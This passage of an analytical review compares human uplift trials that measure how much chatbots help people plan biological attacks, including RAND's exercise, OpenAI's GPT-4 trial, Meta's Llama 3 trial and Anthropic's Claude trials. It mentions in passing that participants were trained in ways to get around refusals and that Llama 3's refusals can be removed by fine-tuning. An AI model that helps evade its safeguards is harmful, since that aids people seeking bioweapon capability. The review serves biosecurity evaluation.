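He describes the 5.24 team's score as almost double that of the corresponding teams. That is true of the two original AI teams in Scenario 3, who averaged 2.81, but the score was about one and a half times the internet-only team's 3.57. He also says that the team was adept at interpreting academic literature about chatbots, whereas RAND's report refers to biology papers. This matters because expertise in chatbots would have made the score look like evidence of what a skilled user can get from AI, while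 biology papers can be used without AI.

*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) also points out that no team had a chatbot without the internet, so the exercise can't show how well people would plan with the chatbot alone. Such a team would have shown whether the AI teams' scores depended on the web, as the accounts from LLM A's users suggest they did, but it wouldn't have helped to measure uplift over the internet, which was RAND's question.

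RAND didn't test models without guardrails or fine-tuned models (those trained further for a particular purpose). Its result therefore covers two chatbots with their safeguards on, in one summer, and is now historical. Brent and McKelvey (2025), also at RAND, argue in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* that three models from 2024 could already guide a motivated user through demanding virology work. Their evidence is what the models could explain in conversation, with no comparison to people who had only the internet, so it doesn't measure uplift. Trials with newer models, such as the one by Hong and colleagues, are a better guide to more recent systems, though their tasks were different.

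### RAND's proposal to brief every team

Mouton and colleagues wanted future exercises to be larger, but larger exercises cost more. They suggested, among other things, giving all teams, with and without a chatbot, baseline information in advance or initial ideas for a plan. This would save participants' time and remove what RAND calls unhelpful variations, which are differences between plans that are unrelated to the chatbot.

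According to the report, for example, some teams knew more than others about biological research with dangerous uses, and some members had competing deadlines and commitments. Teams also disagreed about how much they could realistically achieve, and some settled for less ambitious aims than the scenario set.

A briefing could make the exercise much more precise. If it halved the spread of scores within each group, it would shrink the margin of error as much as recruiting four times as many teams. The exercise could then have detected a difference of roughly half a point instead of one. A briefing is unlikely to achieve quite that much, because people would still differ in diligence and free time. Teams with the same briefing could also differ in how they used the literature during the exercise, which is where the 5.24 team stood out.

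If the briefing contains biology that people would otherwise have learned from the chatbot, the measured uplift will shrink, as it did in the cell-culture example when every student got the folder. The trial would then estimate what a chatbot adds for people who have already had expert help, which a real attacker might not have. If the briefing suggests a plan, the teams may all write versions of it. RAND warns elsewhere in its report that too much standardisation prepares defenders for a narrow set of threats and leaves them exposed to the rest.

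A briefing on the scenario would avoid most of this. It could explain what the fictional group wants, what counts as success and how the experts will score the plan. That might have stopped one team from spending its first page disputing the premise, and the teams would still have had to find the biology themselves.

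## What could each group consult in OpenAI's 2024 GPT-4 trial?

OpenAI published its trial in January 2024, the same month as RAND's final report. It tested more people than RAND did, but they took only 20 to 30 minutes on average over each of five written tasks, while each of RAND's planners could spend up to 80 hours on a plan. Both of OpenAI's groups could search the whole web, but they could read very little of it in half an hour. The pages they opened first therefore mattered a lot, and having a chatbot changed which pages those were.

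### Two cohorts and five tasks

OpenAI recruited 50 experts with biology PhDs and professional laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. It gave GPT-4 to a randomly chosen half of each cohort, making four groups of 25.

Gryphon Scientific, which also helped run RAND's exercise, wrote one task for each of five stages in creating a biological threat: ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. OpenAI says that each task involved a different agent and process so that nobody could combine the answers into one plan, although Walsh describes the tasks as a single scenario. Because the tasks differed, pages found for one would have been of little use for the next, so participants had to start searching again each time.

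Experts from Gryphon scored the answers from 1 to 10. The accuracy score depended on whether an answer included all the key steps, and the completeness score on whether it gave the practical details needed to carry them out. An answer that missed a basic step earned no accuracy points for later steps in the same part of the task. Walsh points out that someone who made an early mistake and got everything else right would score about the same as someone who knew nothing. The rule also makes the scores sensitive to differences in what participants read, because a single page explaining an early step could raise a score by several points.

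### What the rules allowed

| Source | Control group | Students with GPT-4 | Experts with GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search engines, databases, articles | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Prior knowledge | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| GPT-4 | Barred | Standard version | Research version that did not refuse |
| Web browsing by GPT-4 | Does not apply | Switched off | Switched off |
| Other generative AI | Barred | Not ruled out | Not ruled out |
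| Subscription journals | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Papers from the organisers | None mentioned | None mentioned | None mentioned |

OpenAI warned the control group that using any generative AI would disqualify them. The ban covered ChatGPT, other companies' models, and the AI answers that Google was beginning to add to its search engine. This rule is much more explicit than RAND's "only internet access".

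OpenAI told the AI group to use whatever sources they found most helpful. Taken literally, that allowed them to use chatbots other than GPT-4, including ones that could search the web. If many did, the trial measured the effect of generative AI in general, which could be larger than GPT-4's own effect. Participants probably didn't use other chatbots much, since they already had a model they had just learned to use, but OpenAI doesn't report checking.

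The ban on AI was probably easier to enforce among the experts, because they worked at a secure site, gave up their phones, and had a proctor watching their screens. OpenAI says all the sessions were live and proctored, but it describes in-person checks only for the experts. About half of the students used language models every day outside the trial, so some of the control students may have been tempted to use one during it. Any who did would have raised the control group's scores and made the uplift look smaller. OpenAI doesn't say whether it disqualified anyone.

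No rule of this kind can keep out web pages written with AI. *STREAM (ChemBio)* lists such pages as one way AI can influence a control group, although they must have been a smaller problem for OpenAI than for a trial today.

All 100 participants were also trained to use language models, including the half who would not use one in the trial. The training covered how to ask for reasoning and evidence, how to spot invented facts, and common ways to get around refusals. Participants could practise with the models and ask staff questions. OpenAI doesn't mention any similar training in searching databases or the scientific literature. If such training would have helped the control group more than the AI group, leaving it out made the measured uplift slightly too high.

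### A disputed gain

Experts with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher on accuracy and 0.82 points higher on completeness than experts without it. For students, the differences were 0.25 and 0.41 points. GPT-4 didn't save either cohort time or make the tasks feel easier, and innovation scores were low in every group. On the scale from 1 to 10, the experts' accuracy gain falls just short of the 0.9 points that the 10% standard used by Gupta and colleagues in Amazon's study would require.

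None of these differences was statistically significant after OpenAI corrected for multiple comparisons, which make it more likely that some difference will appear significant by chance. OpenAI used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of comparisons. Testing five measures on five tasks in two cohorts would take 50 tests and lower the usual threshold from 5% to 0.1%, though OpenAI doesn't say how many comparisons it corrected for. With 25 people in each group, only a very large effect could meet that threshold.

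OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that the difference would have been significant if it had tested only total accuracy and so made no correction. It doesn't specify whether this is true of the experts, the students or both. It is more likely to be true of the experts, whose gain was more than three times as large as the students'.

Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, argued that OpenAI should not have corrected for multiple comparisons. He thinks the correction suits studies that run many unrelated tests without a prediction, whereas this trial had one obvious question, whether a language model makes people more accurate. Peppin and colleagues later wrote that every study with an internet-only comparison had found a non-significant increase in risk. This is true of OpenAI's trial only if one accepts the correction.

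Marcus is probably right that total accuracy was the natural thing to test. The argument would be stronger if OpenAI had chosen that test before it saw the results, but OpenAI doesn't say in its write-up that it did. OpenAI also points out that the usual methods are designed to avoid false alarms, while missing a real danger could be far worse.

Some of his other evidence is weaker. He notes that on each of the five tasks, more experts reached 8 out of 10 with GPT-4 than without it, and compares this to five coins all landing tails, a 1 in 32 chance. But the five results aren't independent like coin tosses, because the same people did all five tasks. If the AI group happened to include better researchers, it would tend to score higher on every task.

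He also highlights the formulation task, where four of the 25 experts with GPT-4 reached that score, compared with one of the 25 without it. If GPT-4 made no difference and the same five experts would have succeeded either way, random assignment would put at least four of them in the GPT-4 group about 17% of the time. The result justifies a larger trial, but it is weak evidence that GPT-4 makes experts four times as likely to succeed.

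### What people read in half an hour

When a task is limited to half an hour, two people with the same permitted sources can still read very different things. If a student in the control group takes five minutes to find and judge each page, she gets through five pages in 25 minutes. A student who spends ten of those minutes with GPT-4 has time for only three pages, though he may choose them better because GPT-4's answers helped him decide what to search for.

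Most participants stopped well before the five-hour limit, perhaps because they thought their answers were good enough. The median time was 3.03 hours for experts and 3.16 hours for students, and only two of the 100 participants failed to finish in time. OpenAI suggests giving participants more time in future, but extra hours may not change much unless people also have a reason to keep reading, as a real attacker would. If more reading would have let the control group catch up, the trial overstates the uplift for such an attacker.

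OpenAI recorded participants' web searches and their messages to GPT-4, and published charts of how many web pages each participant used and how many messages each sent per answer. Among both experts and students, people with GPT-4 opened fewer pages but took about as long as the control group, so the model seems to have replaced some of their reading without saving time. Students often seemed to send more messages than experts did.

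Individuals varied widely around these averages, and a "small but significant fraction" of the AI group either never used the model or relied on it completely.

The page counts may be incomplete. OpenAI describes people who relied on the model alone as "not submitting any websites", which suggests the count depended at least partly on what participants chose to record. Someone who glanced at a page to check GPT-4's answer and didn't list it would appear to have visited no websites.

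Even an accurate count wouldn't show which pages people read. Someone who read three pages instead of six because of GPT-4 might have skipped three useless forum threads or missed the best paper on the subject. The write-up has a heading for data downloads, but nothing in it indicates that the data name the websites. To find out whether the two groups used the same material, an outside researcher would need a list of the pages used for each answer and a record of which facts came from a page and which from the model.

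On the magnification and formulation tasks, students with GPT-4 did about as well as experts without it. Students gained only a quarter of a point on average from GPT-4 across the five tasks, so they were probably not far behind the experts on those two tasks without it. This may be partly because some students had more experience than OpenAI intended. On a short written task, finding the right page to read may also help nearly as much as having a PhD.

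### Longer answers may not mean more knowledge

OpenAI warns that the gain in completeness might reflect what people wrote down rather than what they found out. The AI group's answers tended to be longer and include more relevant details. Language models tend to produce long answers, whereas people who search the web don't always record every detail they find, even ones they think are important.

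In the cell-culture example, suppose two students read the same supplier's page, which contains ten useful details. One writes a plan from her notes and includes six of the details. The other asks GPT-4 to draft his plan, and the draft includes nine. He would get a higher score for completeness, although both students might have known the same things.

Whether that counts as uplift depends on who carries out the plan. An attacker working alone can use details he knows but hasn't written down. If someone else has to carry out the plan, a fuller document could help.

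The warning may also apply to accuracy, since answers could earn accuracy points only for steps they included. But people are less likely to leave out a key step than a minor detail, so the effect on accuracy is probably smaller.

The scores don't show how much of the gain came from longer answers. The students gained more on completeness than on accuracy, as they would if GPT-4 mainly helped them write more. But the experts, whose model produced even longer lists (18 items against 10 in one example), gained slightly less on completeness than on accuracy. Interviewing participants after each task about details they had left out would have helped separate what they knew from what they wrote.

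### No browsing, and more refusals for students

OpenAI switched off GPT-4's browsing and data-analysis tools for security reasons, and says they could have made the model noticeably more useful. The measured uplift is therefore probably lower than it would have been with those tools.

The models also handled only text, as Los Alamos National Laboratory (2024) noted when it announced a laboratory study with OpenAI. A participant who found a confusing diagram in a paper could describe it to GPT-4 but couldn't show it. The trial would therefore underestimate the uplift from a model that can read images.

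Refusals mainly affected the students. An automated search for typical refusal wording found it in 30 of their conversations, about 10%, and in 3 of the experts' conversations, about 1%. A second check, which used GPT-4 as the classifier, flagged 28 student responses and 17 expert responses. Both checks picked up some technical errors, such as connection problems. The first check suggests refusals were ten times as common among students and the second less than twice as common, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

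Neither figure measures the full effect of refusals. OpenAI observed that people with the standard model spent a fair amount of time trying to get round its safeguards, and others may have avoided asking questions they expected it to refuse. The students' gain of 0.25 points is therefore probably too low an estimate of how much GPT-4 could help without its safeguards, though it is a reasonable estimate for the public version.

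The experts used a different model from the other participants, so GPT-4 may not have helped them more only because they knew enough to use it well. This complicates Marcus's reading of the results as a reason to worry more about experts than about everyone else. Besides lacking refusals, the experts' research version was willing to cite sources with web addresses, some of them invented, while OpenAI found that the standard version often declined to give addresses. A real address could take an expert straight to a useful page, and an invented one would waste a few minutes. OpenAI compared only ten responses from each cohort, so nobody knows how often either happened.

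The experts' accuracy gain was 0.63 points larger than the students', but the trial can't separate the effect of the experts' training from that of the model they used. OpenAI also advises against comparing the two cohorts, because the students had a median age of 25 and were more educated than it had planned.

A later trial was better designed to separate the effect of refusals from the effect of expertise. According to the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), OpenAI randomly assigned both experts and novices to use the internet, the newer GPT-4o, or a version of GPT-4o that didn't refuse. Comparing the two versions within each cohort shows how much refusals reduce the model's usefulness.

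### A model that people could ignore

Participants in the AI group did not have to use GPT-4. OpenAI says the results may therefore understate the model's strength if participants ignored it when it would have helped, but that real attackers might make the same mistake.

If a fifth of the AI group never opened the model and it added one point to everyone else's score, the average gain would be 0.8 points. That figure measures the effect of having access to GPT-4, which is how uplift is defined here, but understates the effect of using it. OpenAI's write-up charts the non-users without stating their number, so readers can't calculate how much these people changed the average gain.

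Leaving out the non-users wouldn't fix this. Some may have skipped the model because they already knew the answer, so removing them would take strong performers out of the AI group while leaving similar people in the control group. Lack of practice with chatbots doesn't seem to explain much. Very few experts used them daily, but OpenAI found that previous use had no effect on accuracy. However, its groups were too small to rule one out.

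The people who relied entirely on GPT-4 may have scored higher than they would have by searching, or they may have copied mistakes that one web page would have corrected. Their results can't stand in for a group that has the model and no internet, because they chose to work that way. The *GPT-4o System Card* describes its groups as getting help from the internet *or* from a model, and doesn't say whether the people with a model could also search. If they couldn't, the GPT-4o trial measured how well the model replaces the internet rather than how much it adds to it.

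### Unequal access to journals

OpenAI doesn't say whether participants could read subscription journals. Its control group could use "articles", but a person without a library login can often read only a paper's abstract. Many of the experts may have had logins through their employers, but OpenAI doesn't say whether those would have worked at the secure site.

Because participants were assigned at random, any imbalance between the two groups would be due to chance and could push the estimate in either direction. If ten of the 50 experts had logins, they would split 7–3 or more unevenly between the groups about 29% of the time. If a login raised accuracy by two points, a 7–3 split would move the measured uplift by 0.32 points, more than a third of the experts' gain.

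Two points is probably an overestimate. OpenAI reviewed participants' searches and concluded that detailed papers were easier to find than it had expected, so a library login may not have added much. Paywalls were a bigger concern in RAND's exercise, where the best team relied so heavily on academic papers. OpenAI already collected background information from every participant, and a question about library access would have shown whether the groups were balanced in that respect.

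## What happens when the AI comes with its own search tools and papers?

OpenAI switched off GPT-4's browsing for its trial. Six months later, Meta published a trial in which the AI group used Llama 3, which could search the web and draw on hundreds of scientific papers Meta had supplied. Several of Anthropic's trials since 2025 have also included search tools. When the AI has such tools, the trial measures the combined uplift from the model, the search engine and any supplied papers.

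### How retrieval works

Suppose a student planning the cell-culture experiment asks a chatbot how often to feed her cells. Without a retrieval tool, the model answers from what it learned in training. If it mixes up two cell lines, she will use the wrong schedule unless she checks it.

With a retrieval tool, the model turns her question into a search query, perhaps the name of the cell line plus "feeding schedule". The software sends the query to a web search engine or a stored collection of documents and gets back the best matches.

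Before anyone asks a question, the software cuts each document in a stored collection into short passages and indexes them. Some indexes match words, while others represent each passage's meaning as a list of numbers, so that a search for "feeding" can find a passage that only mentions "fresh medium". The software picks the few passages closest to the query and adds them to the student's question, and the model uses the combined text to write an answer. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. If the passages don't answer the question, some systems search again with different words, and a "deep research" product may run dozens of searches before it answers.

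Any of these steps can fail. The model may write a poor query, or the collection may not contain the right handbook. The software may fetch a passage without the warning on the next page, or the model may ignore the passage and answer from its training. A student could therefore get better answers from the same model if it had a better collection to search. An upgraded model could also give better answers because it writes better queries, even if its knowledge of biology hadn't improved.

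Web search mostly finds pages that the control group could also open, but a stored collection can include paywalled papers that the control group can't read.

### Meta's trial of Llama 3

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a trial in which teams of two had six hours to write a plan for a fictional biological or chemical attack. Some teams had two low-skill members with no formal training, and others had two moderate-skill members with some training and practical experience in science or operations. Meta assigned each team to the control group or the AI group, but doesn't say whether it did so at random.

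| Resource | Control teams | AI teams |
|---|---|---|
| Internet | Yes | Yes |
| Llama 3 | No | Yes |
| Web search and PDF reading by the model | Does not apply | Yes |
| Code execution by the model | Does not apply | Yes |
| Papers loaded by Meta | None | Hundreds |
| Subscription journals | Unreported | Unreported |
| Other AI tools on the web | Unreported | Unreported |

Meta built the collection with a keyword search for relevant papers because it also wanted to test Llama 3's retrieval abilities. Control teams didn't receive the collection, but they could find and read the same papers online if they thought of the right keywords and the papers were free.

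Experts in biology, chemistry and operational planning scored each plan at four stages of an attack, on measures such as scientific accuracy, detail and probability of success. They then compared and revised their judgments through a Delphi process, and Meta combined the results into one score per plan. Meta found no significant uplift overall, for either size of Llama 3, or for chemical or biological scenarios analyzed separately.

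Meta gives neither the number of teams nor any of their scores. (For its cyberattack trial, in the same paper, it does give the number of volunteers, which was 62.)

### What the null result shows

The extra papers make the null result more informative here, although giving them to only one group usually makes a trial harder to interpret. In the cell-culture example, the model and folder together added 30 points, more than the 20 or 15 that the model added when both groups had the same sources. In any trial where the papers help people with or without the model, the uplift from the bundle is an upper limit on what the model adds when sources are equal. So if Meta's whole bundle really added very little, Llama 3 on its own added very little too.

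The argument fails if the papers did harm. A keyword search finds papers that contain the right words, whether or not they are useful for the task. With hundreds of papers in the collection, the software could have retrieved misleading passages that led the model to give a worse answer than it would have given without them. Teams with only six hours could also have wasted time on the results. These harms were probably smaller than the benefit of having the papers, but Meta doesn't report how often teams used the collection or whether it improved their answers.

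A bigger problem is that "no significant uplift" doesn't mean no uplift. RAND published its team scores, so readers can work out that its results were compatible with a gain of up to 0.8 points. Nobody can do this for Meta's trial. Meta says it ran a pilot study and a power analysis, which calculates how many teams a trial needs to detect an effect of a given size, but it doesn't say what effect size it assumed. If the trial could only have detected a doubling of scores, its failure to find significant uplift isn't very reassuring.

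Meta also doesn't say whether Llama 3 refused requests during the trial. This matters more for Llama 3 than it did for GPT-4, because anyone can download Llama 3 and train the refusals out of it.

### Why a positive result would have been harder to read

If the AI teams had scored far higher than the control teams, Meta could not have told from the scores alone whether withholding Llama 3 would prevent the gain. The gain might have come mostly from the papers, in which case a pair with an ordinary search engine and the same folder could have done nearly as well, and withholding the model would have achieved little. Or untrained people might have understood the papers only because Llama 3 explained them, in which case withholding it would have mattered a great deal. Code execution and PDF reading could also have explained some of the gain.

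A real user might not have such a library, since Llama 3 doesn't come with one. But a keyword search is easy, and someone with moderate technical skill could connect the resulting papers to the model. The bundle seems a fair test for that person, though it seems to give a pair with no training more help than they would really have. Erring in that direction was sensible because Meta was deciding whether the model was safe to release. Meta concluded that releasing Llama 3 carried a low risk of increasing the danger of biological or chemical attacks. The design supports that conclusion fairly well, but outsiders can't check it without the numbers.

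### Anthropic's acquisition trial

Developers usually report their own trials in system cards, the documents they publish with a new model to describe its abilities and safety tests. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 (May 2025) describes a trial in which groups of 8–10 people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring bioweapons. The control group had "basic internet resources". The AI groups also had a version of Claude without safeguards, along with its Research tools, which search the web. Participants could use any software but got no advice on how to use it. Staff at Deloitte, the consulting firm, graded the plans.

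The control group averaged 25%, compared with 42% for people with Sonnet 4 and 63% for people with Opus 4. Anthropic gives the uplift as 1.70× and 2.53×, respectively. Every participant had at least one critical failure, meaning a mistake serious enough to make the plan fail.

Anthropic's threat analysis had put the acceptable limit at 2.8×, and the company decided that Opus 4 was close enough that it couldn't rule out the need for stricter safeguards. That seems right, because the ratio was very sensitive to the control group's average. Opus 4's ratio would have been 2.8× if the controls had averaged 22.5% instead of 25%, and 2.1× if they had averaged 30%. In a group of 8–10 people, journal access for a few members could move the average that much.

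Anthropic also set a higher threshold of 5×, above which it expected significant additional risk. No model could have reached it in this trial, because the control group scored 25% and even a perfect score would be only 4× that. Better sources for the control group would lower the maximum possible ratio further by raising the group's score.

Comparing the two Claude models helps separate the model's effect from that of the tools bundled with it. Anthropic describes the same search tools for both, yet people with Opus 4 scored 21 points higher than people with Sonnet 4. Access to search can't explain that difference, so the choice of model must matter, unless the Opus 4 group happened to be better at the task. Chance could account for some of the gap, since Anthropic gives margins of 11 and 13 points around the two averages. Opus 4 may also do better partly because it searches better, so the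 21 points don't measure its biological knowledge alone.

### The virology trials

Trials with people have become more important as written tests have stopped being informative. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* reports that AI systems rapidly approached perfect scores on most multiple-choice biorisk tests. In its system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026), Anthropic says its most advanced automated biology tests were largely saturated, so it relied mainly on uplift trials and on experts probing the model.

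By then Anthropic had moved from the acquisition task to a harder one, in which people with PhD-level training write a laboratory protocol for a demanding virology procedure. Graders check for 18 possible critical failures, any one of which would make the protocol useless.

Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) gives the AI group's average as 0.668 and the uplift over the internet-only group as 1.97×. Anthropic had registered in advance that an uplift above 2× would be an important signal. Dividing 0.668 by 1.97 gives an average of about 0.34 for the internet-only group. If that average had been half a percentage point lower, the uplift would have reached 2×.

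The Opus 4.5 trial ran for four days, while an earlier one with Opus 4 ran for two, and Anthropic attributes the later control group's higher score to the extra time. In the Opus 4 trial, the AI group averaged 0.498 with an uplift of 1.82×, which implies a control average of about 0.27. Comparing Opus 4.5's users with those earlier controls would have given an uplift of 2.4×, but Anthropic was right not to do this, because the Opus 4.5 users had the extra days as well. The reported ratio barely changed between the trials, but it understates how much more the newer model helped, since the gap between the AI and control groups grew from about 22 points to 33.

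Three months later, in the Opus 4.6 card, Anthropic gave Opus 4.5's score as 0.61 instead of 0.668, without explaining the change where it reports the figure. If the control group's score stayed at 0.34, the uplift would drop to about 1.8×, though whatever lowered Opus 4.5's score may also have changed the control group's.

People with Opus 4.6 scored lower, at 0.52, and averaged more critical failures (6.6, against 5.6 with Opus 4.5). They had three days instead of four, and Anthropic says this may explain some of the difference. The card charts the groups' scores but doesn't state an uplift ratio.

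Anthropic also lowered its warning threshold from an average of 4.5 critical failures in the AI group to fewer than 1.8, and it no longer mentions the 2× ratio. The decision now depends less on what the control group could read. But the threshold also no longer measures uplift, because virologists who could write a nearly flawless protocol without help would cross it.

The card for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) gives more numbers. Anthropic reports that 12 people used Mythos Preview, 10 used Opus 4.6 and 6 had only the internet, and that everyone had 16 hours for the task. It also confirms that the model had search and research tools. People with Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures and wrote significantly better protocols than the internet-only group.

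The card's text doesn't include the control group's average, but *RSP Evaluations*, a third-party summary of the card, gives it as 0.27, read from the chart. On these figures, if one of the six people in the group had found a better paper and scored 0.3 higher, the average would rise to 0.32 and the uplift for Opus 4.6 would fall from about 1.9× to 1.6×.

Anthropic also ran Mythos Preview five times without a human participant and with more tools than the biologists had. These runs averaged 4.0 critical failures, slightly fewer than the biologists who used the model. The biologists may have added little to what the model could write alone, but the difference in tools means the comparison doesn't isolate their contribution. It also doesn't show how much came from the documents the model found.

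### What Anthropic reports about each trial

Besides the acquisition and virology trials, Anthropic ran a creative biology trial for the Opus 4.6 system card. It asked 20 molecular biologists with PhDs to write reports on novel biological workflows, with one group using Claude and the other using only the internet. The Claude group scored about twice as high, but the graders didn't broadly agree that any plan was highly creative or likely to succeed.

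In none of these trials does Anthropic report whether it gave either group any papers.

| Trial and card | Participants | Time allowed | Could the model search? | With AI | Control | Stated uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acquisition, Sonnet 4 (May 2025) | 8–10 per group | Up to 2 days | Yes | 42% | 25% | 1.70× |
| Acquisition, Opus 4 (May 2025) | 8–10 per group | Up to 2 days | Yes | 63% | 25% | 2.53× |
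| Virology, Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 10 with AI, 11 without | 16 hours over 4 days | Unreported | 0.668, later 0.61 | Not in text | 1.97× |
| Creative biology, Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 20 in all, split unreported | Up to 20 hours over 3 days | Yes | Not in text | Not in text | About 2× |
| Virology, Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 10 with AI, 6 without | 16 hours over 3 days | Unreported | 0.52 | Not in text | Unreported |
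| Virology, Mythos Preview (April 2026) | 12 with AI, 6 without | 16 hours over 3 days | Yes | 4.3 critical failures | Not in text | "Significantly better", no ratio |

The group sizes and hours for the Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 virology trials come from the Mythos Preview card. In the two models' own cards, Anthropic says it gave them search tools for "knowledge-based evaluations", but it doesn't say whether those included the virology trials. If Opus 4.5 couldn't search and Mythos Preview could, some of Mythos Preview's improvement over Opus 4.5 could come from the tools.

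Anthropic says little about the control groups beyond "internet only." It doesn't report whether they could read subscription journals, whether it blocked other companies' chatbots, or what anyone searched for. A control participant with several days and no supervision could easily have asked a free chatbot for help.

Anthropic chose the internet as a comparison deliberately, arguing in a Frontier Red Team post on biorisk that a model's usefulness should be measured against the most easily accessible alternative. But in the Mythos Preview card it says it measures uplift relative to the tools available in 2023, and the internet has changed since then. *STREAM (ChemBio)* suggests keeping the control group away from certain search engines and websites for this reason. If Anthropic's controls read AI summaries above their search results in 2026, or papers published after 2023, they had better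 resources than people had in 2023. The trials would then understate uplift over the 2023 baseline, even if they accurately measure uplift over today's web.

Gupta and colleagues write that Anthropic's assessments relied on expert judgment, with no control groups or predefined statistical thresholds. That may be true of its earlier work, but not of the trials in the table. Those trials had control groups, although the groups aren't properly described.

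### Trials with no internet-only group

Anthropic calls a second Mythos Preview study an uplift trial, though it had no control group. All ten participants had the model while they wrote plans for a catastrophic biological scenario. Anthropic asked expert graders whether the model had substantially uplifted each plan. The graders had no plans from an internet-only group for comparison, so they had to guess how well the same people would have done without the model.

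Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) describes its human-run tests but doesn't mention an internet-only group. One exercise paired five biologists with AI specialists to work out how to protect a crop from an engineered disease. Two of the teams had a plant disease expert and three had a general microbiologist, and graders couldn't reliably tell their work apart. Anthropic takes this as a sign that generalists with the model largely overcome their lack of expertise. But the specialists and generalists might have done equally well with only a search engine. Seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model, though no team tried it that way.

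Anthropic says in the same card that it may skip uplift trials for models that don't push the frontier, because they are unlikely to change its conclusions. This is reasonable for a minor update, but it means that risk assessments of newer models can rest on comparisons made with older ones, whose search tools may have been worse. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside review, urges Anthropic to scale up its human-run evaluations and to have third parties run new tests and independent risk assessments.

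### Other developers

Other developers have published few comparable reports. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) covers seven companies. It lists a trial for Anthropic and "None" for the other six, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. OpenAI and Meta had published trials in 2024, so the comparison presumably counts only tests of newer models.

Outside the companies' own system cards, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* describes a pilot that compared people using OpenAI's o1 model and the internet with people using only the internet. The pilot was too small to produce statistically significant results.

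The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from another developer, includes a human uplift study and charts each participant's total score, so readers can see whether one or two people account for the average. The developer concludes that Beam's contribution to biological weapons capability is immaterial relative to "the open-weight baseline", meaning models anyone can download. This comparison differs from Anthropic's. If those models already help people far more than a search engine does, Beam could add nothing beyond them and still give its users a large uplift over the internet.

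## What happens when both groups are handed the key paper?

Meta gave its collection of papers only to the AI teams. In February 2026, Zhang and colleagues published a trial run jointly by Scale AI, a data company, and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. Both groups in that trial received the same key paper for one task. The AI group did no better than the control group on that task, although it did far better on almost all the others. The researchers suspect that the shared paper is the reason, and they may be right, but the trial was not designed to test this.

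### Who did which tasks

Ten of the 57 novices came from mostly non-technical backgrounds, such as English and film. Over two months they worked on six sets of biology questions, with a limit of 90 minutes to six hours for each question. The other 47 had technical backgrounds and knew Python. They did the two remaining sets, which had three coding tasks of up to five hours each and one virology design task of up to 13 hours. Most did only one task.

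By the study's counts, the ten non-technical participants made about 390 of roughly 450 attempts, so the overall result probably depends heavily on how well those ten did with AI. They alternated between having AI and having only the internet, so they still knew anything they had learned from a model when they moved on to an internet-only question. That could have raised the control scores slightly.

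### A search tool for one group

The AI group could choose among several mid-2025 models, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and, from about halfway through the trial, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. It also had Gemini Deep Research, limited to one request an hour. The control group had only ordinary web search.

The hourly limit on Deep Research reduced this imbalance, because a participant could make only one or two requests on a 90-minute question. AI-group participants used Deep Research in 37.5% of their tasks. Comparing the tasks with and without it wouldn't isolate its effect, because participants chose when to use it and may have saved it for the questions they found hardest.

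The open web also contained some of the answers. A few participants found that questions from two public test sets were online in full. The researchers cut one set short and, for the other, asked participants not to look at the answers. If anyone in the control group looked anyway, the measured uplift on those questions is too low.

### What the 4.16 means

The study's headline figure of 4.16 is an odds ratio, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.63 to 6.87. *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a University of Virginia commentary, repeats it as "roughly 4x more accurate", but accuracy rose from about 5% to over 17%, which is closer to three and a half times.

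Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. Someone who gets 5% of questions right has odds of 5 to 95, or about 0.053. Multiplying those odds by 4.16 gives 0.219, which corresponds to an accuracy of 18%. When success is rare, an odds ratio is fairly close to a ratio of accuracies, but the two diverge quickly as success becomes more common. If the control group had been right half the time, the same odds ratio would have put the AI group at 81%, only 1.6 times the control group's accuracy.

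From a baseline of 5%, the confidence interval corresponds to an accuracy of 12% to 27% for the AI group. This gain of 7 to 22 percentage points is large compared with those in RAND's and OpenAI's trials, though the tasks were very different.

The gap was wider than average on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about troubleshooting laboratory work with viruses. The control group scored 0.051 and the AI group 0.277. Each question lists several statements, and participants must select all the true ones and no others. On the shortest questions, which have four statements, a random guess would be right about one time in 16, or 6%. The control group, which had 90 minutes and a search engine, scored about the same as that. Zhang and colleagues also counted how many changes each answer needed to become correct, which gives credit for near misses, and the AI group did better on that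 measure too.

### The task with the paper

Both groups received a published paper that documents the method behind the long virology task, and they began the task with up to two hours to read it. Six parts followed, the first lasting up to an hour and the others up to two hours each.

| Task | Control group | AI group | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting questions | 0.051 | 0.277 | +0.226 |
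| Questions on human pathogens | 0.104 | 0.413 | +0.309 |
| One of the three coding tasks | 0.167 | 0.778 | +0.611 |
| Long virology design task | 0.582 | 0.534 | −0.048 |

This was the only one of the eight sets without a statistically significant difference between the groups. Zhang and colleagues suggest that giving both groups the paper changed the task from finding literature to reading it.

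The best evidence for this comes from a separate test in which the researchers gave the task to models alone, with web access but without the paper. The models consistently found and cited the appropriate literature. So if nobody had received the paper, people in the AI group could probably have got equivalent material from Deep Research, while some of the control group might never have found it. Giving the paper to everyone would remove that advantage, as the folder did in the cell-culture example.

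A participant in the control group also wrote that a model seemed less necessary for this task than for others, because there was less information to find and summarise. That fits the explanation, but it is one person's guess, and that person didn't have access to a model.

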